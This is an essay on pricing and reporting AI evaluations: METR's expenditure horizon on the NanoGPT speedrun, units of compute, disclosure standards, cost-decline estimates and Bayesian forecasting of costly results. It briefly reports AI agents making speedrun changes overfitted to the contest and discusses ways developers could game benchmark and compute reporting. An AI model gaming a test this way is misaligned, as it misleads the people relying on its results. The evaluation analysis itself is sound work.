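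The cost ranking of real models also changes with the task. Erol and colleagues compared models with an expert available as a fallback. In that setup, the small model Llama 3.1 8B added two-digit numbers for about 1/400 of what OpenAI's o1 cost, but on competition mathematics it cost $15.33 per problem, against $2.03 for o3-mini. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the prices are long out of date.

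Cost-of-pass is biased against methods that use extra compute to improve reliability. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and taking a majority vote over four answers raises that to 70%. The cost quadruples but the success rate rises by only a sixth, so each success costs 3.4 times as much. Erol and colleagues accordingly found that majority voting and self-revision rarely justified their cost. That is the right conclusion for someone who can check each answer and try again for free. But a hospital that has to act on the first answer might be willing to pay four times as much for the extra ten percentage points. METR similarly notes that going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

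With the full curve, buyers can choose based on what a solved task is worth to them. If it is worth $100, the best choice in the table is A at $10 per task, for an average gain of $40. If it is worth $10,000, the best choice is B at $1,000 per task, for an average gain of $7,000.

### Measuring against people on the same budget

METR (2026) proposed the last measure in the table, the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. The horizon is $100 for System A and $1,000 for System B. With this measure, unlike METR's time horizon, the agent and the person have the same budget, which includes the cost of experiments.

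METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR concluded that a further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026.

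The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR reran their programs. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best models and would have accepted only about half to three fifths of the speed-up. Some of the rest came from changes overfitted to the contest, such as stopping training the first time the model being trained reached the target.

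The horizon depends heavily on what human work costs, which is hard to estimate. METR recalculated it under three assumptions.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The two models swap places in the first row, although METR describes the ranking as roughly preserved. The invented systems also swap places if people cost a tenth as much, because A still matches people at $1 per task while B falls behind them at every budget in the table. The $14,400 in the last row is more than METR spent on any run, so it depends on an assumption about how the curve would have continued.

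METR's comparison is slightly unfair to the agents. The human figure covers only labour, while GPU experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, partly because METR's setup was wasteful. The two contributors each spent $3,000–4,000 on computing across all their records. METR expects a cheaper setup would not change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' progress had slowed so much. The results are also dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* pointed out that the study left out Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and several newer models have since come out.

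If agents improve enough to beat people at every budget, the two curves will never cross and there will be no horizon to report. METR suggests then switching to a ratio, such as a person's cost divided by the agent's cost for the same score.

### Tokens, dollars or hours

McFadyen and colleagues put tokens on the horizontal axis, while ARC Prize and METR's speedrun study use dollars. The choice of unit can change how a result looks.

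Tokens are the easiest unit to record, and a token count stays accurate when prices change. But a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, companies split text into tokens differently, and a single total mixes cheap tokens with expensive ones. A token count also leaves out everything else an agent uses. For example, most of the cost of METR's speedrun runs went on experiments, which a token count would not include.

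Dollars can cover all of these costs and allow a comparison with people's wages. But they reflect a company's pricing as well as its technology, so a price cut moves the whole curve to the left even though the model is no better. When the tested model isn't on sale, as with the December version of o3, the price is a guess.

Hours are a familiar measure of work and matter to anyone with a deadline, but they are the weakest of the three measures of compute. The 88 hours that OpenAI's thousands of agents spent on Navier–Stokes are not comparable with 88 hours of one agent's work, and faster chips shorten the time without reducing the work. METR considered converting money back into hours of human labour but found this awkward when experiments are a large part of the cost. At $150 an hour, $1,000 of chip time would count as almost seven hours of human labour, even though no one worked those hours.

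Some testers limit the number of turns, or how many times a model may act and see the result. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro allow up to 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues had to use their own runs to estimate that this limit was about 16 million tokens. A model that writes more per turn would get a bigger token budget under the same limit.

Dollars seem best for a chart that buyers will read, as long as the tester also publishes the number of tokens of each type, the hours of chip time, and the date of the prices. Readers need these to recalculate the cost when prices change, because they can't work out the token counts from a dollar total alone.

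### Secrecy, expense, scaffolds and gaming

Companies may object that a budget is a trade secret, because it hints at how a system works and what it costs to run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, where some details are too dangerous to publish. Under this standard, the developer shows those details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and prints a statement from that body in the report. Developers could do the same with budgets they consider sensitive. They may not need to often, since a token total doesn't reveal a model's size, and OpenAI chose to publish one for its Navier–Stokes proof.

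The cost of large compute budgets is a more serious obstacle, especially for independent testers. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks, at $1,000 per attempt, would cost up to $500,000. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, leaves open in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

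Testers can reduce the cost by taking the whole curve from long runs, as McFadyen and colleagues did, if they accept that its low end is only approximate. They can also try the largest budget on a random sample of tasks. One $1,000 attempt at each of 20 tasks would cost at most $20,000 and would estimate system B's 80% to within about 18 points, which is enough to show that B scores far above the 25% it got at $10. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. It also wants to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows.

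A curve still depends on the scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffold may account for some of the differences they found between benchmarks. The International Network's guide gives a sensible rule for choosing a scaffold. Testers should always mark answers the same way, but how they prompt and set up each model should depend on what they want to learn. They should use identical settings to see how models respond to the same treatment, and the settings that suit each model best to find out what it can do. ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra, one with a standard scaffold and one with OpenAI's own tools, roughly follow this division.

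Developers will also try to look good on whichever measure becomes popular. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models' time horizons were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, all on publicly known topics. A company could raise its horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. It could also game compute reporting by giving only the budget at which its system leads, charging a low price during the testing period, or counting ten privately written answers as a single attempt.

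Publishing the whole curve over a range chosen by someone else prevents the first of these. Preventing the others requires token counts and a description of how the system picks its answer. Luck can also inflate a curve that tracks an agent's best result so far, so METR did at least 40 reruns of every speedrun solution reported as progress.

### What standards ask for and what developers publish

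Under STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, a report meets the minimum if it states how the testers prompted the model, what tools the model had and how they sampled its answers. For full credit, it must also state the resource limits, such as the maximum time or number of tokens. The standard does not require scores at several different limits.

Its specimen report does include some, and shows how easily they can mislead. The invented model scores 47.3% with standard settings, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% with the better scaffold, a larger limit and the best of five answers. These scores show that the scaffold added 5.3 points, but not how much of the next 11.1 came from the larger limit and how much from picking the best of five.

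*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against this standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available, but listing test conditions in full was one of the things all three did poorly.

Official guidance has begun to cover budgets. The US standards agency NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, one of the responses, the draft covers limits on agents' tokens, time and cost, and rules for when to stop an open-ended task. The International Network's guide, which followed in July, tells testers to record every change they make while trying to improve a model's performance, and how it affected the results. But it leaves tests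 of agents, where budgets vary most, to other documents, including NIST's draft.

Public records still fall far short of this guidance, as the survey by Reuel and colleagues showed. They also grouped results from different organisations for the same model and measure. Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 groups, and readers often can't tell why because so many settings are missing. The project now asks developers to publish the reasoning budget, output length, and harness (another word for scaffold) with each score.

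A company's disclosures also vary from one announcement to the next, as they did with the three famous proofs of 2026. METR notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 compares the model with what a person achieved in a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. A fair comparison also requires reporting how much compute the model had.

### A minimum disclosure

A useful minimum report can be short. The table lists what these proposals ask for and what outsiders lacked in the cases so far, with entries for system B.

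| What to publish | Example for system B |
|---|---|
| Model version, scaffold and tools | October version, standard scaffold, no internet |
| Largest budget per task, and what counts towards it | $1,000, including all tokens and chip time |
| Compute used, by type, with the date of the prices | 4 billion tokens read, 300 million written, 900 chip-hours; prices of 1 October |
| Attempts, feedback, and who or what chose the answer | One attempt; the model could run the tests |
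| Scores at several budgets | 25% at $10, 60% at $100, 80% at $1,000 |
| Failed attempts that ran out of budget | 3 of 20 |
| Tasks tried and runs left out | 100 tasks; two earlier runs to adjust the scaffold |

Testers already have most of this information in their logs. They can take the scores at lower budgets from the same runs as the score at the highest budget, so these need little or no extra compute. Developers who consider the amounts of compute secret could show them to an outside body and publish the rest.

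A headline too short for all seven items can still give scores at two budgets: "System B solves 80% of these tasks at up to $1,000 each, and 25% at $10." If a developer adds only one more fact, the most useful is probably how many failed attempts ran out of budget, which helps readers judge whether a higher limit would have raised the score.

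## How soon does an expensive result become cheap?

Costs per task go out of date quickly. Matching o3's best score on the original ARC-AGI puzzles became more than 100,000 times cheaper in nineteen months. That is an extreme case, though. Published estimates of the usual rate of decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, so an expensive result may not become cheap soon enough for readers to ignore its budget.

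### Four estimates

If reaching a fixed score costs P₀ today and the price falls r-fold a year, then after t years it costs

P(t) = P₀ / r^t

The estimates disagree about r.

In 2025, Epoch AI chose milestones on six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score, and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that matched each one. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond fell 40-fold a year, and rates across all the milestones ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The highest rates come from short series. For GPT-4o's score on GPQA-Diamond, the series has only four models, and the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens in seven months. That is a drop of about 60-fold, and extending the fitted line to a full year makes it nearly 900-fold. Epoch AI warned that the fastest drops were recent and might not last.

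A price per token misleads when newer models write more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied tokens by prices to get the cost of running a whole benchmark, and fitted

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t

Here logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and t is time in years. With natural logarithms, e^(−β₂) is the factor by which cost falls each year at a constant score. The data include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since a sensible buyer would ignore the rest. Between April 2024 and November 2025, costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, 11.7-fold on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench figure is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall.

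They also estimated where the savings came from. Costs fell about 4.6-fold a year even for models that anyone can download and run, where competition leaves little profit margin to cut. Cheaper chips explain a factor of about 1.4, which leaves roughly threefold a year for better algorithms.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 47% per quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. This study, also from Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on the mathematics tests and 7- to 10-fold on the games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of scoring 75% on GPQA-Diamond. This cost 30 cents per question with an o3 model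 in January 2025 (presumably o3-mini, since the full o3 went on sale in April) and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index for the whole market, as statistical agencies do for computers, and found a much slower fall. At constant capability, the list price per token fell about 40% a year (1.7-fold) between January 2025 and July 2026. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. The index fell in steps, when they released more capable models at about the same price as the old ones, and Zhu found no such steps between January and July 2026.

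| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a score | Late 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A full run of a benchmark, on the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens from all models, at equal capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

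### Why they disagree

Part of the gap comes from measuring the price of tokens instead of the price of finished work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two ways to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. The total cost fell about threefold even though the price per token nearly tripled, so an index of token prices would have shown a rise. Token prices can also make a result look cheaper than it is, because early reasoning models had modest prices per token but generated far more tokens.

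Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. But the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which was applied to every earlier month, and they covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Zhu accepts that these data cannot be used to test the 13-fold figure.

The age of the achievement matters at least as much. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar spread on GPQA-Diamond, where prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. An average over many score levels therefore depends on how many of them are new. CatalystNeuro's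 *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* reports that the cost of reaching one level of Artificial Analysis' index fell from $1.22 per task in February 2026 to $0.022 in August.

Some of the measured fall may also not be real. Small, cheap models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and leaked benchmark questions would also raise their scores. Zhu found possible signs of leakage in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the fall in the main index from about 40% a year to 29%.

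For work that resembles a benchmark, a price drop of 5- to 13-fold a year seems a reasonable range. The 900-fold figure covers a few unusual months, and Zhu's index instead measures what the market as a whole charges.

### The best score keeps getting more expensive

Reaching a given score gets cheaper over time, even as the cost of reaching the top score rises. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

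Token prices show a similar split. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but that flagship prices followed almost no steady trend because reasoning models cost so much more than others.

Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how much of the progress in scores was associated with higher spending. They compared how fast scores rose over time with and without holding the cost of each run constant. Among the best-value models on GPQA-Diamond, holding cost constant reduced the yearly gain from 1.30 logits (a 3.7-fold increase in the odds of a right answer) to 0.68 (a twofold increase), so about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. The share was much smaller on the AIME and SWE-bench Verified, where scores under a tight spending limit rose almost as fast as scores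 without one.

The "half" figure is a correlation that depends on which models are included. Among the seven models that set records on GPQA-Diamond, controlling for cost made no difference to the trend. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of time from the effect of spending, but it would still be wrong to conclude that half of all AI progress came from larger budgets.

### Paying at every use

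How a developer achieves a gain affects what it costs later. If training costs T, people use the model N times, and each use takes c of inference, then

cost per use = T/N + c

A billion dollars of training costs ten cents per use when spread over ten billion uses, and one cent when spread over a hundred billion, but having more customers does not reduce c.

In October 2025 Ord argued, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, that most of the benefit of reasoning models comes from using more compute at inference. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), with the earlier Sonnet model that it probably started from. This separated the gain at the same number of tokens from the further gain from writing more tokens.

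| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens, and customers pay for those tokens on every query. The comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and Ord had to assume which model was the starting point. Ord also notes that the split might be different in later generations, which outsiders lack the data to check.

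Epoch AI accepted much of this but replied that the burden is temporary. If the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, a 30-fold increase disappears in about a year and a half to two years. It added that the fall could slow, since models below a certain size probably cannot be capable agents, however well trained.

This is a good answer for anyone who can wait for today's ability to get cheaper. It doesn't help someone who always wants the newest ability, because by the time the 30-fold increase has disappeared, the best model may need another. Ord's argument is therefore mostly about what the best performance costs at any moment, and it fits the rising costs that Gundlach and colleagues found.

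Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects to treating all increases in spending alike. Suppose a model uses $1 of compute on a task that would cost $100 of a person's time, and its successor uses $10 on a task that would cost $1,000. Spending per task has risen tenfold because the model is doing a bigger job, but it is still 1% of the human cost, and the same step could happen again without raising that share. If the successor instead spends $50 on the original $100 task to improve its chances, one more doubling will make it as expensive as the person. Greenblatt counts only this second kind of increase as inference scaling.

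Greenblatt expects a model's costs to rise in proportion to task length up to some point, and much faster beyond it. On work that is easy to check, doubling the length of task a model can complete might take eight times the compute. Its cost relative to a person's then quadruples with each doubling, so a model that starts at 1% of human cost would cost as much as a person on tasks ten times as long.

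Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost, with the Olympiad gold medals as a likely exception. This is an informed guess, since Greenblatt's charts use made-up data. AISI later found that the tokens needed for a successful run grow no faster than the time a human takes to do the task, which is consistent with the guess.

In Ord's three benchmarks, spending clearly rose for the same tasks, since the exam questions did not get longer. But the amounts are tiny compared with wages. An expert who charged $100 an hour and took half an hour to answer a science question would cost $50. A model's cost per question could rise from one cent to 30 cents and still be less than 1% of that. The increase starts to matter on long agentic tasks, where a run can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

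### From $15 million to $1,000

Take Willison's rough price of $15 million for the OpenAI effort that settled the Navier–Stokes problem. To find how long it would take for the same work to cost $1,000, solve the price formula for t:

t = ln(15,000,000 / 1,000) / ln r

| Yearly fall | Years until it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | 6.0 |
| 10-fold | 4.2 |
| 13-fold (47% per quarter) | 3.8 |
| 50-fold | 2.5 |

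The starting price matters less than how fast it falls. Binder's estimate of $2.7 million for the proof alone is less than a fifth of Willison's figure, but if the price falls 47% per quarter, starting from the lower figure means reaching $1,000 only eight months sooner. A constant rate is probably too simple an assumption. If the yearly fall starts at 75-fold, slows evenly to 4.7-fold over two years and then stays there, the price reaches $1,000 after about four and a half years.

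These projections are for benchmark prices and may not apply to a single hard discovery. A cheap model can score 75% on GPQA-Diamond without solving the hardest quarter of the questions, but a discovery is one problem, which might also be beyond that model. Until a cheap model can solve the problem, there is no meaningful price for solving it with that model. Once one can, the cost of the result may drop suddenly. Something similar happened even on a benchmark. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026), the cost of reaching a given FrontierMath score barely changed for about a year, then fell sharply in mid-2026.

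"The same result" is also hard to define. Now that the Navier–Stokes proof is public, a model can reproduce it for almost nothing, but we learn little from that about the cost of discovery. People want to know what it would cost to solve another equally hard problem, and nobody can measure the difficulty of an open problem in advance. This is less of a problem for benchmarks, because their questions stay the same.

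Compute is only part of the cost. Commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader called Mira expected the price of finished, trustworthy work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, because it includes retries, checking and a person to approve the result. Suppose the mathematicians who directed OpenAI's agents had cost $200,000. If the cost of compute fell 47% per quarter, the mathematicians would cost more than the compute in less than two years, and the total could not fall to $1,000 unless AI took over their work. Another reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in prices may come from a subsidy that could end.

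The cost may also fall faster than that. OpenAI spent more to finish sooner by trying many approaches at once, and most of that work probably led nowhere. A team that knew in advance which approach to take could have spent far less with the same model. But for outsiders, the price starts to fall only when a comparable model goes on sale.

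## How should a forecaster update on a costly or narrow result?

A forecaster who reads that AI has solved a hard problem has to decide how far to move some probability, such as the chance that an ordinary laboratory could rent the same ability within two years. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move:

odds after = odds before × P(headline if the claim is true) / P(headline if it is false)

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. If the headline would probably have appeared either way, the ratio is close to 1 and the forecaster should barely update, however impressive the result.

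A forecaster needs to update separately on whether the ability exists, how much compute it takes, and how broadly it applies. A sound proof settles the first question immediately. For the other two, the forecaster has to compare how likely the headline would be if the ability were general and took little compute with how likely it would be if the ability were narrow and took a lot.

### A worked example

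Suppose a company announces that its AI system has solved a well-known open problem in mathematics. The system might be general and cheap, solving 20% of comparable problems for about $1,000 each, or narrow and costly, solving 1% of them for about $1 million each. Before the announcement, the forecaster gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the system is general and cheap. All these numbers are invented.

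The headline omits the budget and the number of problems tried, so the forecaster guesses that the company tried 100. A general system would almost certainly solve at least one of them, and a narrow system would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100). The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, which raises the probability that the system is general from 20% to only 28%.

Now suppose the company discloses that it tried n problems and solved exactly one. At a success rate of p per problem, the chance of that result is np(1 − p)^(n − 1).

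| Disclosed result | Chance if general | Chance if narrow | Likelihood ratio | New probability of "general and cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 5 solved | 41% | 4.8% | 8.5 | 68% |
| One of 20 solved | 5.8% | 17% | 0.35 | 8% |

Both rows start from the original 20%, not from 28%, because the disclosed count already includes the headline success. One success in 20 leaves the forecaster less convinced than before the announcement, because the general system would usually have solved about four.

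The budget needs a rougher judgement. A company with a cheap system might still spend $1 million per problem to finish sooner. Say it would do so 20% of the time, and a company with a costly system 80% of the time, for a ratio of 1/4. A budget of $1,000 might go with 40% of announcements from a cheap system and 2% from a costly one, for a ratio of 20. Multiplying these ratios into the odds gives the probability that the system is general and cheap:

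| | $1,000 per problem | $1 million per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One of 5 solved | 98% | 35% |
| One of 20 solved | 64% | 2% |

The headline alone moved the forecast by 8 points, while the two missing facts could move it to almost any value. The middle results are sensitive to the guesses. Using a ratio of 10 instead of 20 for the small budget lowers the 64% to 47%. The multiplication also assumes that the budget and the number of problems tried are independent under each explanation. That isn't quite right, because a company that spends $1 million on each problem will probably try fewer problems.

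Some cases are mixed, such as a system that is general but costly. It would be no use to a small laboratory this year. But if costs fell as fast as they have on benchmarks, work that costs $1 million now would cost $1,000 in roughly three to four years, so for a forecast about 2031 the system would be nearly as good as a cheap one.

### How much did the forecaster already know?

The likelihood ratio also depends on what the forecaster knew before seeing the headline. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, February 2022) describes a disagreement between Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of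 the industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the July 2025 gold revealed little about progress because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI had solved before. In May, for instance, Google had announced that a version of Gemini solved a harder problem from the USA olympiad. The new models' main achievement was reliability, since they made no logical errors on those five problems with only a single submission.

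Christiano and Epoch AI can both be right, because most of the evidence arrived between 2022 and the contest. A forecaster who had ignored AI for those three years should have made Christiano's whole update in July 2025, but one who had followed the 2024 silver medal and the spring results had already made most of it.

Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* listed what different outcomes would mean. For example, a gold for AlphaProof might mean nothing if the problems happened to suit brute force. Writing this down beforehand makes it harder to decide afterwards that a result was trivial or momentous.

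### Trend lines with mixed budgets

Forecasters often extend a line through past record scores. As a simple model, suppose

score = a + b × years + c × log₁₀(budget)

where b is the yearly gain at a fixed budget and c is the gain from a tenfold larger one. If the budgets behind the records grow by a factor of 10^g each year, the line through the records rises by b + cg points a year. With b = 10, c = 6 and budgets growing tenfold a year, it rises by 16 points, and 6 of those come from spending. If companies then stop raising their budgets, the line slows to 10 points a year even though the technology is improving as fast as before.

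Holding the inference budget fixed removes the effect of added compute from the trend, but a low cap understates progress. The formula treats c, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, as constant, but on some tasks newer models gain more from each increase than older ones do. A trend line fitted at a low cap leaves out that improvement, as AISI's security horizons showed.

| Question | Most useful trend |
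|---|---|
| When will businesses use AI for this work? | Score at a fixed dollar cost below a person's wage, with the system choosing its own answer |
| What could a well-funded attacker do? | Score at the largest budget the attacker could afford, counting any success in repeated attempts |
| When will AI make a discovery of this kind? | Best result at any budget, together with the number of problems tried |

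Even a trend line with a fixed compute budget applies only to its problem class. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from an index instead of measuring them directly. But the gap is much too large to ignore when using a benchmark trend to forecast when AI could do a company's research.

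### How the wording of a question decides the answer

Forecasting sites turn claims about AI into yes-or-no questions, and the answer can depend as much on the rules as on the technology. For the olympiad bet, Christiano spelled out the rules on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market. The system had 4.5 hours for each day's problems. It could write many candidate proofs and choose one automatically, but a company could not make 100 full attempts and report the best. People could translate the problems into formal language only if the translation would not help a human contestant.

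These rules fixed the time and the selection of answers but not the compute, so a company with a larger cluster could try more approaches in the same 4.5 hours. If a company did not disclose its running time and its system seemed to benefit from very large budgets, Christiano would assume that it had run too long. That is a sensible way to settle a bet because it rewards disclosure. An undisclosed budget is weaker as evidence of heavy compute use, because nearly all published results omit a token limit, including many results that used little compute.

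Christiano and Yudkowsky had also left the deadline unclear. Christiano meant an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had written of the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano would have given 10% instead of 8% if companies could keep attempting the 2025 problems until December, and a far higher probability if any past olympiad counted. Manifold's market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* allowed only the 2025 problems and required a report within a month of the contest. The timing made no difference because the results came within days, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

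The wording did matter for another of Christiano's predictions, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano normally counted problem 6 as the hardest, but switched to problem 3 if that was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as happened in 2024. AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3 that year, so it didn't meet Christiano's rule. It would have met a rule that simply required solving problem 6, except that it took too long. In 2025 the winning models solved every problem except the hardest, so the gold medal prediction came true but the hardest problem prediction did not.

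Manifold's questions about the Riemann hypothesis had bigger gaps. *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* requires peer review and publication in a prestigious journal. Alpöge released only code, with no readable paper, so the question could still resolve to "no proof", which bettors had put at 75%, years after proof checkers certified the result. Bettors gave 3% to *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, and a proof found with Anthropic's model counts against that claim. Its rules sensibly extend the deadline if people are still checking a proof. The rules of *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* would have counted an AI that recited a human's proof from memory. Anyone who read these as three estimates of the same event would have been badly misled.

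The answers to similar questions about ARC-AGI and FrontierMath would have depended on the compute budget and the model's availability. In December 2024, "Will an AI score 85% on ARC-AGI?" would have resolved yes at o3's larger budget and no at the smaller one. "Will an AI pass 20% on FrontierMath by May 2025?" would have resolved yes on OpenAI's own figure, but no if the rules required an outside test of the publicly available o3. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would pass a 90% threshold with OpenAI's tools but miss it with the standard scaffold.

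A question about whether AI can solve a broad range of math problems cheaply could read: "Before 1 January 2028, will a model on public sale solve at least 20 of these 100 listed open problems, each for no more than $1,000 at list prices and within 72 hours, with no human help after the first prompt and every proof checked in Lean?" It should also say whether the $1,000 covers failed attempts and what happens if someone else solves a listed problem first. A forecaster who only wants to know whether AI can make such discoveries at all should drop the price limit and the public-sale rule but keep the list and the proof checker.

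### The record of forecasts

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI abilities would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of predictions with what happened. The table also includes some forecasts that predicted faster progress than occurred.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
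| FrontierMath score (Todd, August 2025) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like a Millennium problem (survey of AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
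| Progress in the scenario *AI 2027* | The scenario's own pace | About 65% of that pace, later revised to 75% |
| 50% time horizon of 8 hours (which Greenblatt had thought plausible) | August 2025 | Not reached by then |

The last two rows come from *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt had expected that much larger reinforcement learning runs might produce a jump. Progress sped up in 2025, to perhaps 50% above its historical rate, but there was no jump.

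Todd attributes the slow forecasts partly to assuming a rate between the faster trend since 2024 and the older one. Todd had also expected a wider gap between benchmark problems with known answers and new mathematics, and so gave only a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. That forecast discounted the benchmark results too heavily for being narrow. Readers could make a similar mistake about cost with the o3 result on FrontierMath, by taking the lower retest score as a sign that progress was slow.

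Forecasters missed most badly on the Riemann hypothesis. An earlier Metaculus snapshot, listed beside *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021), had a median of April 2044 and a range from June 2030 to February 2075. By mid-November 2026 the estimate had moved to 2035. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, adds that Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before. Yet on 6 October OpenAI had released solutions to hundreds of open problems, including one on a weaker form of the hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta's report that most of the October results took a single prompt, while Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann proof. The October release was therefore better evidence of broad ability with little human help than the Riemann proof was, and forecasters should probably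 have moved their estimates further in response to it.

Some of the lag was inertia, because many Metaculus forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, as Mowshowitz notes. They probably expected a date earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Mowshowitz also reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a proof a 0.05% chance within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude's biggest error was not treating the question itself as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about a sudden proof when they have heard that one may exist.

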